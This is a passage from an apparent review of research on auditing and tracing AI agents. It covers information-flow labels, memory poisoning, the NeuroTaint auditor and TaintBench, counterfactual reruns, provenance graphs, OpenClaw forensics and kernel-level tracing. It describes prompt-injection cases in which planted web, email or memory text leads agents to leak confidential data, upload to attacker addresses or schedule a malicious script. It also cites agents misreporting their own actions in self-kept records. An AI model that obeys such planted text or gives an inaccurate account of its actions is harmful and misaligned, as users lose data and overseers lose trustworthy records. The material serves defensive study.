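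Dai and colleagues compared full propagation with a version that let only three of the seven labels pass between agents. They also tried a smaller policy with four labels. Each harmless task in the tests has a harmful counterpart. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the system completed the harmless task and blocked the harmful one.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Pairs handled correctly |
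|---|---|---|---|
| Seven labels, all passed on | 12.7% | 90.6% | 79.0% |
| Seven labels, three passed on | 22.8% | 88.7% | 69.4% |
| Four-label policy | 22.1% | 88.7% | 71.5% |

Keeping four labels local did about as much harm as adopting the smaller policy. More surprisingly, passing on every label didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. This is probably because SafeFlow blocks an action only when the action is risky, it uses data from a risky source, and no exception applies, so labels can spread widely without stopping many tasks. The plain integrity rule has no such exceptions. The workflows also had only 3 to 10 steps, which gave labels little room to accumulate.

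The exceptions depend on models reconstructing what happened, and attackers can interfere with that reconstruction. When Dai and colleagues disguised the tools and targets in harmful workflows, attacks succeeded 24.5% of the time. SafeFlow also fails if the record lacks a link between two steps, because the checker then has no path to block.

Labels are even harder to preserve when agents run on different systems and one of them may be compromised. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with software that sits between agents and their tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting the two. The software labels the output of certain tools, such as those that extract text from images, as untrusted, and signs each label with a secret key that the agents never receive. It also keeps its own record of the untrusted text that has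 entered each agent's conversation.

The signature and the record stop different attacks. A compromised agent might change a label from untrusted to trusted before passing it to another system, and the signature exposes the change. Or it might take a genuine trusted label from an unrelated result and attach it to a dangerous call. The label's signature is still valid, so only the record shows that the agent had also read untrusted text. When Yocam and colleagues removed either part, the attack it had stopped succeeded.

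With both parts in place, none of the 24 attacks succeeded, whereas all 24 did with no defence. Ordinary unsigned labels also stopped all 24 as long as everything ran within one trusted system. The experiment was small, with a single model of half a billion parameters, but the blocking rule doesn't depend on the model or on the wording of an attack. The rule needs a complete list of the tools to distrust, and an attack through an unlisted tool succeeded.

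A message that passes through the software carries its label to the next agent. But if an agent paraphrases the untrusted text and sends it by another route, the label is lost.

Label creep appeared even in this small test. The software blocked one of three legitimate tasks, the payment of an invoice whose number came from a scanned image. All three tasks finished after an approval step marked only that number as trusted and logged the decision, but the approver then has to notice if the invoice is forged.

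### Labels in long-term memory

Many agents save notes that they read again in later sessions. An attacker's text can enter a summary, and the summary can enter another summary, until the agent treats the content as its own knowledge. (TaintBench, a benchmark for tracing influence in completed runs, includes cases that cross sessions.) Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, sign every memory entry and record which earlier entries the model had in its prompt when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the old entry influenced the new one. The new entry $c$ gets the label

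$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p} \; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

where $p$ ranges over the earlier entries, and larger numbers mean less trust. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. An untrusted label therefore survives any chain of summaries in which every link exceeds the threshold.

A threshold low enough to keep a label through one summary may still drop it after five. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each step, so the fifth link's weight is about 0.22. A threshold of 0.30 would drop the label there, and they conclude that chains of this length need a threshold of 0.10 or less. The weights came from a script, so the right threshold for a real agent is unknown. A lower threshold also leaves more harmless entries labelled.

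If no link exceeds the threshold, the entry counts as trusted. An attacker who tricks the scoring model into giving low weights can therefore remove the label, and the tainted answer stays. Ouyang and Hou note that a company can reverse this default and accept more false alarms. In scripted tests of three memory attacks, MemLineage stopped all three, while signatures alone stopped one.

Memory also has to settle conflicts between sources. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses, and updates those probabilities with every new report. A report's weight is the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for how confident it sounds. The source score matters because attackers can phrase false reports confidently, and a scoring model gave such reports an average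 reliability of 0.96.

In the simulation, four trusted reports established a fact, and the attacker then sent up to 50 false ones from a source with a trust of 0.2. The false reports never changed the value the memory held. A memory that followed the majority switched to the false value by the tenth report, and one that kept the latest value switched at once.

The attacker then sent the same false reports through a trusted tool. When the memory scored the reports by the tool's trust level, the attack succeeded every time. When the reports kept the label of their original source, the attack never succeeded. Singh set these labels by hand and did not build a system to track them, so the second result shows what correct labels would achieve if an agent could maintain them.

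The same cap also blocks true corrections. When accurate updates came from a source with a trust of 0.3, the memory's accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest condition. This is partly because of the update rule. With two possible values, a report from a source with a trust of $r$ multiplies the odds of the reported value by $r/(1-r)$. At $r = 0.2$ this is one quarter, so each report counts as evidence against its own content. As a result, 50 false reports do no damage, but a customer who writes repeatedly to correct an old address would raise the probability that the memory assigns to the old one. A rule that ignored such reports would still keep the old address until a more trusted source confirmed the change.

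## Tests of tracing influence in completed runs

A policy engine has to treat everything in the prompt as a possible influence, because it must decide before the call goes out. After the run, an auditor has more time and can look for the inputs that actually influenced the call. If the agent in the Project X run sent private mail to a stranger, the auditor wants to know which of the twelve emails in the prompt led to the call. NeuroTaint, the auditing program that *Ghost in the Agent* introduced in April 2026, tries to find this out from the agent's log.

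### How NeuroTaint links a source to an action

A developer first lists which tools are sources and which are sinks. As the agent works, NeuroTaint adds each tool call to a graph, along with its arguments, its session and labels identifying the source events its data came from. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels next to the text and writes the graph to disk, so a later session can load both. Reading a saved note restores its labels but doesn't raise an alarm, because NeuroTaint only makes a judgement when the log reaches a sink.

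For each sink call, it takes every source with a path to that call and compares the source's text with the call's arguments. It runs four checks, starting with the cheapest:

- **Canary.** NeuroTaint adds a random code to the text a source returns. If the code turns up in an outgoing email, the email almost certainly copied from that source.
- **Wording.** It finds the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and counts a match if this is at least 15% as long as the shorter text.
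- **Meaning.** It converts both texts to embeddings and measures how similar these are. The threshold is 0.60, or 0.85 for text that came out of memory or a document search.
- **Fragments.** It splits a long source into chunks of a few sentences and compares each chunk separately, because one planted line barely changes the embedding of a whole web page.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint runs a removal test. It replaces the source's text with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call, using the model's self-reported certainty as the confidence score. When several sources could be responsible, NeuroTaint removes them one at a time.

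In one of the paper's examples, NeuroTaint queries the agent again without the suspicious email. However, the prompt printed in the paper instructs a judge model to predict what the agent would do, so the test predicts the result of a rerun without running the agent again. This keeps token use low, at an average of 457 tokens per query.

### Paraphrase, a changed tool and a delayed reuse

The paper illustrates the method with three attacks on real agent frameworks. In the first, an agent built on GPT-Researcher reads web pages and writes a memo. One page contains a hidden instruction to include a confidential patient note, reworded in polished analyst language. The agent then writes in the memo that the patient has lung cancer and names the drug. The memo repeats no exact phrase from the page, but its meaning is close enough for NeuroTaint to connect the two.

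In the next case, an AutoGen agent looks up instructions on the web and would normally pass them to a tool that runs code. A poisoned search result contains a claim that compliance rules require the agent to submit its results to an outside address first, and the agent calls an upload tool instead. NeuroTaint's judge concludes that the agent wouldn't have done this without the search result. The attacker's web address appears word for word in both the search result and the call, so a simple text search would find it, although the paper presents the case as one that leaves no trace in the call's arguments. The earlier attack, in which an outsider gets the Project X summary sent to the contractor, is a better example of an attack that leaves no such trace, because the user's own request already contains the contractor's address.

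The last attack takes several days. An agent that uses Mem0, a memory library, stores a document with a confidential revenue forecast of $84.6 million. In a later session the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and repeats the figure. The log of the later session shows only that the agent read its own memory. The saved labels let NeuroTaint trace the figure back to the original document.

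Tracing an attack to an agent's memory depends on the log showing that the agent read that memory. Some agents fetch memories with a logged tool call, but some frameworks insert relevant memories into the prompt without one. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested both arrangements with GPT-4.1. When the agent had to fetch the planted text with a logged call, all 80 successful attacks left a record of the agent reading memory before sending data out. When the framework inserted the text, none of the 141 successful attacks left one. The record is weak evidence of an attack, because 25% to 58% of harmless runs left the same one, depending on the model. Leong calculates that if 1% of runs were attacks, fewer than 4% of the runs flagged by this record would be attacks.

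### Results on TaintBench

The NeuroTaint team found no benchmark that labels which source influenced which sink, so they built one. TaintBench has 400 scenarios, 20 on each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half of them the source is meant to influence the sink, and in the rest it isn't, though both usually appear in the run. Two team members reviewed every scenario template before anyone computed a score. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. A scenario counted as flagged if NeuroTaint flagged it in at least three of five runs.

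NeuroTaint flagged 187 of the 200 scenarios with a flow and 16 of the 200 without one. Its precision (the share of flags that were right) was 0.921, and its recall (the share of flows that it flagged) was 0.935. A baseline modelled on FIDES had a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540. The table groups the 200 flows by the evidence needed to find them.

| Evidence needed | Scenarios | NeuroTaint recall | Baseline recall |
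|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 15 | 100% | 60% |
| Shared wording | 45 | 100% | 80% |
| Shared meaning | 85 | 88.2% | 47.1% |
| Fragments of a long source | 15 | 100% | 40% |
| Removal test | 40 | 92.5% | 42.5% |

Ten of the 13 misses were cases of shared meaning. In seven of those, the agent had reworded the text several times, and in two the text had passed through memory or another agent. The tenth was a borderline case the team included to test the threshold. In the other three misses, the removal test did not detect that the agent's choice of action had changed.

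The false alarms are more worrying, because NeuroTaint flagged all 14 controls whose output shared a topic with the untrusted source but did not derive from it. Otherwise, it wrongly flagged only one of 140 ordinary controls, one of six in which the model could have written the output from general knowledge, and none of 40 clean runs.

In office work, a source and an output normally share a topic. A summary of Project X will resemble the outsider's email about Project X even if the model took every fact from the colleague's report. NeuroTaint's overall precision is high partly because TaintBench has so few controls of this kind. If half of the 200 controls had been like these 14, and NeuroTaint had done equally badly on them, its precision would have been about 0.65.

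The scenarios are also less varied than their number suggests, because every framework runs versions of a common set of templates.

### The FIDES-style baseline

The team designed both NeuroTaint and the benchmark around the same three kinds of flow, which gives NeuroTaint an advantage on that benchmark. On two older benchmarks that label unsafe actions, it did little or no better than the baseline. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall (1 is perfect), was 0.994 on the basic version of InjecAgent, compared with 0.993 for the baseline. The two had identical scores on ToolEmu.

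The baseline's results on TaintBench also look wrong. It flagged nothing on four frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), missing all 40 of their flows. A labelling rule should work the same way on any framework, so the baseline probably failed to recognise these frameworks' tools or the paths between them. It found 108 of 160 flows (67.5%) on the other 16 frameworks.

Even that figure is lower than the real FIDES rule should achieve. FIDES, the runtime monitor that Costa and colleagues built, labels each tool call by everything in the model's prompt, so it should flag every sink call made after the model reads untrusted text in the same session. But the baseline missed 23 of the 40 flows in which the source changed the action. It also missed 25 of 30 flows across sessions or agents, although FIDES labels follow data into storage and would survive if the memory system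 kept them.

A faithful version would have a recall of 0.95 or more if data in memory kept its labels, because it would then probably miss only ten scenarios with trusted or unlabelled sources. It would also flag nearly every control in which a source comes before a sink. If the 40 clean runs were the only controls not flagged, its precision would be about 0.55. NeuroTaint's advantage is therefore that it raises far fewer false alarms, 16 against perhaps 160, but it misses some flows. Those misses are probably acceptable in an audit but not in a policy engine that has to stop every attack.

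### Thresholds and stronger models

*Ghost in the Agent* describes its thresholds as rounded values and mentions no separate data for choosing them. When the team varied each threshold on TaintBench, the overall score changed little, so the result doesn't depend on one exact setting. However, the same values may not suit other agents' logs.

The meaning check normally needs a similarity of 0.60, but the paper raises this to 0.95 for "safe-control policies", which it doesn't define. If these are the policies for the benchmark's harmless controls, NeuroTaint was much harder to trigger in the scenarios where a flag would count as a mistake, and the reported precision is too high.

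The team also ran the scenarios with stronger models as the agent. Recall was 0.905 with GPT-4.1, but only 0.521 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6. Most of this drop probably comes from agents that ignored the planted text. TaintBench's labels describe what is supposed to happen in a scenario, so if the agent resists the attack and NeuroTaint correctly reports nothing, the benchmark counts a miss. So the figures don't measure how well NeuroTaint traces influence in a strong agent's runs. Current models resist simple injections even better, so anyone repeating the test would need to label each run by what the agent actually did.

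Stronger models were more clearly useful as reviewers. NeuroTaint passed its 203 flagged flows to a model that decided whether to block each action as unsafe. GPT-4.1 mini blocked 126 of the 187 real flows and Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 179, and neither blocked any of the 16 false alarms. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to Opus, but each blocked one false alarm.

The reviewers got a lot of help from their prompt, though. It said that the source was untrusted or sensitive and that test markers in an output counted as unsafe. It also told them to treat mere topical overlap as safe, and 14 of the 16 false alarms were of that kind. The team didn't test a reviewer that read the whole run without NeuroTaint's flags, so it isn't clear how much the graph contributed.

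### What a removal test can show

Suppose an auditor really does rerun the agent without the outsider's email, and this time it doesn't send the private mail. This is evidence that the email caused the call, but the agent might have behaved differently on a second attempt anyway. The quantity that matters is a difference between two probabilities,

$$P(\text{call} \mid \text{full prompt}) - P(\text{call} \mid \text{prompt without the email})$$

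and one rerun is a single draw from the second. If the agent makes the call 60% of the time with the email and 50% without it, half of all single reruns would wrongly suggest that the email was decisive. Twenty reruns of each version would still leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses this problem with a tool that reruns the agent many times from a chosen step and reports the range of outcomes with confidence intervals. Repeated runs are needed even when the model's temperature (the usual control on randomness) is set to zero, because the outputs of hosted models still vary slightly with how the provider batches requests.

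Rerunning from an early step also redoes every random choice after it, so a step that had nothing to do with the failure can appear to matter. Shah's tool therefore attributes the failure to the last step where redoing the decision still changes the outcome.

Removing one source at a time is also misleading when sources act together. If the agent sends the mail only because one email supplies an address and another supplies a reason, removing either prevents the call, so each looks fully responsible. If two emails contain the same planted instruction, removing either changes nothing, so neither appears to have had an effect. NeuroTaint provides for the first case but would tend to miss the second. Shah uses Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. In a simulated failure with two joint causes, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of a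 true total of 0.91. Shah has tested the method's accuracy only on simulations of this kind, where the right answer is known.

It is also possible to measure the change in probability directly. *CausalArmor* (2026), a defence that works while the agent is running, scores each part $X$ of the prompt $C$ by its effect on a proposed action $Y$:

$$\Delta_X(Y; C) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

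This avoids repeated sampling, but it needs the model's token probabilities, or those of a stand-in model that may behave differently.

Removing a text by any method creates a new situation for the agent. An agent that reads "No relevant information found" may search again or give up, so the result partly reflects the placeholder. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) handle a similar problem with a placebo. They study honest mistakes by office agents, and have other models pick one step of a failed run and replace the action there. They then rerun the agent five times with the new action and five times with the original, and count only the difference in success rate. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points, and no model could repair five of the failures. An auditor could use the same control by also rerunning the agent with the email left in.

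The reruns must also start from the agent's actual state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 mid-run states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They continued each state with a fixed program in place of a model, so any difference had to come from the restoration. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time, because the snapshots left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. An auditor who checked only that the reruns agreed with each other would have missed the error. However, the error never changed whether the task succeeded, and the test doesn't show how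 much such errors affect a real model.

NeuroTaint's judge avoids all of these difficulties by not rerunning anything, but its predictions may be wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested similar judgements about coding agents that had failed. They asked four leading models to name the step where each run went wrong, then restarted the agents from intermediate steps to measure the chance of success. The chance of success had not dropped at 66% of the steps the models named, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. NeuroTaint's judge may do better, because judging one source and one action is easier than picking one step out of a long run. Comparing its answers with real reruns would show whether it does.

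### Influence that the user authorised

Even a perfect removal test would show only that an input influenced an action, not that the input was an attack. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. In one version the user supplies Alice's account number, and in the other the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The payment is the same and equally authorised in both versions, but in the second, removing the tool's result prevents it.

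In all 24 such pairs, a score like *CausalArmor*'s moved towards "attack" when the value came from the tool, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score more than switching to an unauthorised action did. Ahad and colleagues also tested *AttriGuard* (2026), which checks whether an agent would still propose the same call if outside text had less control over its actions. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

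The same problem affects the forecast in the Mem0 example. NeuroTaint correctly finds that the stored document influenced the report. But a user who asks for an operations report may well want the forecast in it, so the auditor still has to compare the action with the request.

### Rebuilding dependencies from ordinary logs

NeuroTaint has to run while the agent works, because it adds canaries and saves labels. Many auditors will have only an ordinary log, which lists calls in order but doesn't show which call used which earlier result. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, July 2026) presents a prototype that reconstructs these links afterwards. It represents a run as a graph of activities (the tool calls) and entities (files, values and other results), much like the W3C's provenance format.

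AgentTrails starts with exact evidence. It extracts identifying strings $K(e_j)$, such as a filename or web address, from each result $e_j$. It then links the result to a later call $i$ if the call's arguments contain one of them:

$$K(e_j) \cap \text{refs}(\text{args}_i) \neq \varnothing, \quad j < i$$

Next, the program looks for weaker signs of dependence, such as a shared table column or search term, and stores these only as candidate links. A language model can then propose changes to the graph. The program accepts a change only if it refers to real nodes, follows the order of events and fits the graph's format. Exact links, candidates and the model's edits stay distinct, so an auditor can see how much each link depends on guesswork. In one physics calculation, the graph showed which constants went into an intermediate result and which later steps reused it, even though the related calls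 were scattered through the log.

Wu and colleagues built AgentTrails for debugging and for reusing successful workflows, and did not test it on attacks. AgentTrails would connect the poisoned search result to the upload call through the attacker's web address. It would probably miss the email that got the Project X summary sent to the contractor, because the call contains nothing distinctive from that email.

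They acknowledge that there are no ground-truth benchmarks for judging such graphs. As a start, they marked 234 dependencies by hand in 10 logs, and they describe the first results as promising without giving scores. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in their survey. None of the 25 benchmark entries they catalogued covers the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to the final action, and taint-tracking benchmarks label only whether a source influenced a sink. A tool could therefore score well while getting the steps in between wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that more tasks of the same kind won't fix this, and that researchers need to release labelled links and replayable runs. A person can mark a reused filename by hand, but can't reliably see from a log that an email changed the agent's choice of tool, so labels for that kind of influence would have to come from rerunning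 the agent repeatedly.

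## What run records and forensic studies can reconstruct

An auditor needs the right records to rerun an agent or search its log for links between calls, and few agents keep all of them. Which records exist after a run depends mostly on what developers chose to save for debugging, before anyone considered an audit.

### What an audit record has to contain

An ordinary log may show that task B ran after task A, but Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, points out that it doesn't explain why a model chose B over C. Alnasir argues that explaining the choice may require a record of the model's version, its exact input and how software prepared that input, the settings of the model call, any confidence estimate, the decision rule and the action that followed.

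An office agent needs much the same list, plus the origins of its inputs, the changes to its memory and the user's approvals. Suppose the agent in the Project X run has sent private mail to a stranger. The table shows what an investigator can't establish if any one item is missing.

| Missing item | What stays unknown |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt before each call | Whether the model had the planted line in its prompt when it requested the call, or the program had already shortened that email |
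| Origin of each part of the prompt | Which of the twelve senders wrote the line |
| Model version and settings | Whether a rerun tests the same model, since a newer version may ignore a line that the old one obeyed |
| Tool calls with arguments and results | What the agent sent, to which address, and whether the mail server accepted it |
| Memory changes | Whether the instruction came from a note the agent saved weeks earlier, based on an email that the user has since deleted |
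| Approvals and policy decisions | Whether the user approved the message, what the approval request displayed, and which rule let the call through |

### A graph of prompts, responses and decisions

PROV-AGENT, Souza and colleagues' extension of the W3C provenance model, puts several of these items into one graph. A model call uses a prompt and a description of the model, including its provider, name and temperature. The call generates a response, which the graph attributes to the agent. An edge connects each tool execution to the model calls that informed it. The graph represents the agent's decisions as data, so a later step can take one as input. It also includes the ordinary computing tasks around the agent.

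To capture all this, a developer adds a one-line marker to each tool and sends model calls through a wrapper that saves the prompt, response and settings. Tools without the marker and model calls that bypass the wrapper are missing from the graph.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a planned metal 3D-printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of a part, a physics model predicts the effects of several control settings, a scoring routine rates them, and an agent that queries GPT-4o picks one. Each decision influences the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one bad choice could affect many later ones. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the demonstration used a workflow that imitates the real one.

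The team gives five example queries. A user can trace a decision back to the first sensor reading, list the options and scores the agent had for layer 2, or retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice. A user can also trace a decision forward to the later steps it affected, or trace faulty data from its source to everything it reached. The evaluation includes no figures for accuracy, completeness or overhead, so it shows only that the graph can represent the answers.

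In the Project X run, the same kind of query would return the full prompt that preceded the `send_message` call, but it wouldn't single out the email that mattered.

Alnasir adds that PROV-AGENT is mainly for agents built on large general-purpose models, but that classifiers and other models without prompts also make decisions that need recording. Many agents contain such a model, for example a detector that screens tool results for planted instructions. If the detector wrongly passed the outsider's email, an auditor would also want the detector's version and the score it gave the email.

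### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

Investigators will often have to work with an agent that nobody set up for an audit. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines one such agent, OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine. It takes requests through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can send email, control a browser and run commands. Gruber and Hilgert read its source code, installed it on a virtual Linux machine and copied the whole disk after each action they performed. Comparing successive copies showed which files each action had changed.

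The richest evidence was the session transcript, a file with one entry per line. It contains the user's messages, the model's replies, any reasoning the model's provider returned, and each tool call with its arguments. Each call shares an identifier with its result. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from an index, so the contents survive. Gruber and Hilgert also found current and earlier configurations, memory notes, files the user had uploaded, and the history of scheduled jobs.

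Other records disappear quickly. OpenClaw may remove entries from its register of subagents (temporary helpers that the main agent starts) an hour after creating them. Its runtime logs record when each tool call started and ended, and in these tests they also listed the tools available to the model. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. OpenClaw deletes any log older than 24 hours when it next starts, so restarting the agent after an incident may destroy evidence.

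With these files, Gruber and Hilgert could often follow a chain from the user's request through the model's reasoning to a tool call and its result. They could rebuild some other links too:

- A Telegram message in the transcript includes the sender's name, account number and the time, which connects a request to an account.
- The transcript records the agent's own reads and edits of its memory files, so an investigator can recover earlier versions. Changes that the user made in a text editor leave no such record.
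- A subagent's transcript marks its instructions as coming from the "user" even though the main agent wrote them. A separate record connects the two sessions, and without it an investigator might blame a person for the agent's own request.

For the Project X run, a transcript of this kind would contain the request, the text of the emails and the call with the attacker's address, in that order. This is enough to establish what the agent did and that it received the planted line before making the call.

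### Where the reconstruction stopped

OpenClaw doesn't save the complete prompt it sends to the model. It assembles each prompt from its configuration, memory files and the conversation, some of which may have changed by the time someone investigates. A list of the inserted files sometimes survives, but it gives only their names and lengths and may describe only the most recent state. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. An investigator therefore couldn't rule out that a note in the agent's memory had helped the planted line succeed.

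The recorded reasoning is incomplete too, because the provider decides how much of it to return. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries, along with data that only the provider can decrypt. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they also cite research in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. The outsider's email could therefore still have influenced the agent even if the summary omits it.

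Researchers could not make the agent OpenClaw behave identically twice, even when they held fixed everything they could control. The same request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a file of tasks that the agent checks periodically. Configuration files and folder layouts were the same every time, but the choice of tools and the notes the model wrote varied. An investigator who finds no scheduled job therefore can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. Even a complete set of inputs may be consistent with several explanations of what the agent did.

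The study covers one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, and examines only the data stored on disk. Gruber and Hilgert carried out all the recorded actions themselves and give no success rate for tracing real incidents. Other agents may leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert review an earlier forensic study of Microsoft's AutoGen framework in which investigators recovered no structured record of tool calls, partly because newer versions had dropped the runtime log.

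### Labels in the operating system

A transcript also doesn't record what happens after the agent finishes. For example, an attacker could get an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler would then run the script without any tool call, possibly long after the agent has exited.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks such effects from inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It uses eBPF, which runs small programs in the kernel. Some of these programs copy the agent's messages to the model just before encryption and the replies just after decryption, so the agent's code needs no changes. Others monitor the system calls that start processes, open files and use the network.

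When an agent sends a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe assigns it a number. The number then passes along a few defined routes:

1. A process passes its number to any process it starts.
2. A file receives the number of the process that writes to it.
3. A process that opens or runs the file picks up the file's number.
4. A message sent through a network socket carries the number to the process that receives it.

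Bao and colleagues tried this on two attacks. In the first, the scheduled script opened a connection that gave the attacker control of a command line. The scheduler isn't descended from the agent, but the script still carried its number, so AgentLoupe could connect the attacker's session to the conversation that produced the script. In the second attack, one session wrote a malicious command into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions, and a later session ran the command when the user made an ordinary request. The number on the file linked the two sessions. AgentSight, an earlier monitor, watches only the agent's own processes and matches events partly by how close together they occur, so it would miss both links, according to Bao and colleagues' analysis.

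They measured the overhead with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaging five runs of each task.

| Task | Time without monitoring | Added by AgentLoupe | Added with label passing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a code repository | 167.1 s | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Writing a program | 100.4 s | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| Compiling source code | 23.0 s | 7.7% | -0.1% |

Most of the added time comes from passing the labels along. Differences of a percent or two could be noise, since one figure is negative and the number of model calls varied between runs.

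If nothing stopped them, the numbers would spread to every process that opened a file the agent had touched, and then to every file those processes wrote. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new number at each independent prompt and storing a link to the old one. In the `AGENTS.md` attack, the later session had its own number and a link to the session that wrote the file. The tool also prevents older numbers from replacing newer ones and numbers from crossing directly between sessions, but it logs each case. Users can set numbers to expire and can exclude noisy files.

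Resetting the label this way would be unsafe in a policy engine, because the poisoned file can still influence the model after the user types a new prompt. It suits an audit better, since an investigator can follow the stored links backwards. Expiry is riskier, because an attacker could wait until the label expires.

AgentLoupe's numbers identify conversations with the model, not individual inputs. In the Project X run, it could tie an outgoing connection to the agent's session, but all twelve emails would share one number. NeuroTaint can pick out a single source but works only from the agent's own log. AgentLoupe also recognises model traffic by keywords in OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats. It caps each captured piece at roughly 128 KiB and marks any it cuts short, so the record of a very long prompt might be incomplete.

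Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often AgentLoupe links unrelated events or misses real connections, or how accurately the language model rates the danger in each finished trace. The model did rate both attacks at threat level 5.

### The agent's account and an independent one

An agent can also keep its own record. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose a format with separate fields where the agent states, at every step, why it chose an action, what it concluded from the result, and how this changed its plan. The record also identifies the person or team under whose authority the agent acts and which retrieved passages entered its prompt.

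They argue for these fields because a log of calls can't show intent. Suppose two agents investigate a failed database connection and make identical calls to check whether the database is listening for requests. One may be working through a standard checklist, while the other noticed a clue in the error message. Recording the reasons in a fixed format could also let a company analyze thousands of runs, for example to find out how often its agent changes its plan after the first step.

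But the agent writes these fields itself. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that it may invent a justification afterwards or write something plausible but empty. A hijacked agent may also write what the attacker's text suggests. Vispute and Kadam therefore add three recorders that run independently of the agent. A proxy around each tool server logs the requests and replies, a trap in the command shell logs each command before it runs, and a background process logs changes to files. The agent can read these logs but has no permission to alter them.

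After the run, a script compares the two records. It looks for calls the agent left out, calls it reported but never made, and calls whose tool name or inputs differ. From these it calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam describe one such mismatch from their own deployment, in which an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn.

The March 2026 paper on this method includes an evaluation plan and mentions a preliminary deployment, but it reports no test results, neither fidelity scores nor a rate of detected errors. The shell trap also seems weaker than the paper suggests. The paper states that the agent can't disable it, but an ordinary shell command can clear a trap of this type, although the log would include that command. Kernel monitoring of the kind AgentLoupe uses is harder to avoid because it doesn't rely on the shell.

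A high score would mean only that the agent reported its actions accurately. If the hijacked Project X agent recorded that it had sent the top email to the attacker, it could score a perfect 1. The independent logs would prove where the email went, and the agent's stated reason would be a lead to check, perhaps by rerunning the step with saved tool results to avoid touching the real mailbox.

### Can an outsider trust the record?

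Whoever runs the agent can usually edit its logs, including the independent ones. This is a serious problem when a customer, regulator or court has to rely on records the company kept, though it hardly matters to a developer looking for a bug.

A tamper-evident log makes later editing detectable. One common design gives each entry $e_i$ a fingerprint computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

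$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Changing the third entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. The operator could still recompute the whole chain, or cut off its end, so someone else has to hold a copy of a recent fingerprint.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works on tracing agents. None of the systems they compared, including PROV-AGENT, is described as having traces that are tamper-evident or attested (backed by a guarantee an outside party can check). Narrower protections exist. MemLineage signs the entries in an agent's memory, and Yocam and colleagues' software signs the labels that pass between agents. But neither a signature nor a fingerprint makes a record's contents true, so even a perfectly preserved record can contain a wrong inference about which email caused a call.

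No benchmark in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence to action, because each type covers a different part. Document-search benchmarks label the evidence behind each claim but include no tool calls. Prompt-injection benchmarks include attacks and tool calls but don't label the evidence. Neither of the two memory benchmarks tests tracing a memory to its source. No type fully covers recovery, such as removing a poisoned memory and repairing what it affected.

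There is no agreed way to measure how complete a log is. Completeness is hard to measure because a missing event leaves nothing to count. Wang and colleagues suggest running agents in a test environment that records everything and scoring other logging systems against its records. They also recommend separate scores for links that software logged directly and links that a person or model inferred, because a single score would mix checkable facts with judgements.

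The review's findings apply only to the 71 works it covers, 17 of which were preprints. The researchers started from 15 well-known works and followed citations, without an independent second reviewer. Their search could easily have missed a commercial product with tamper-evident logs.

### What EU law requires

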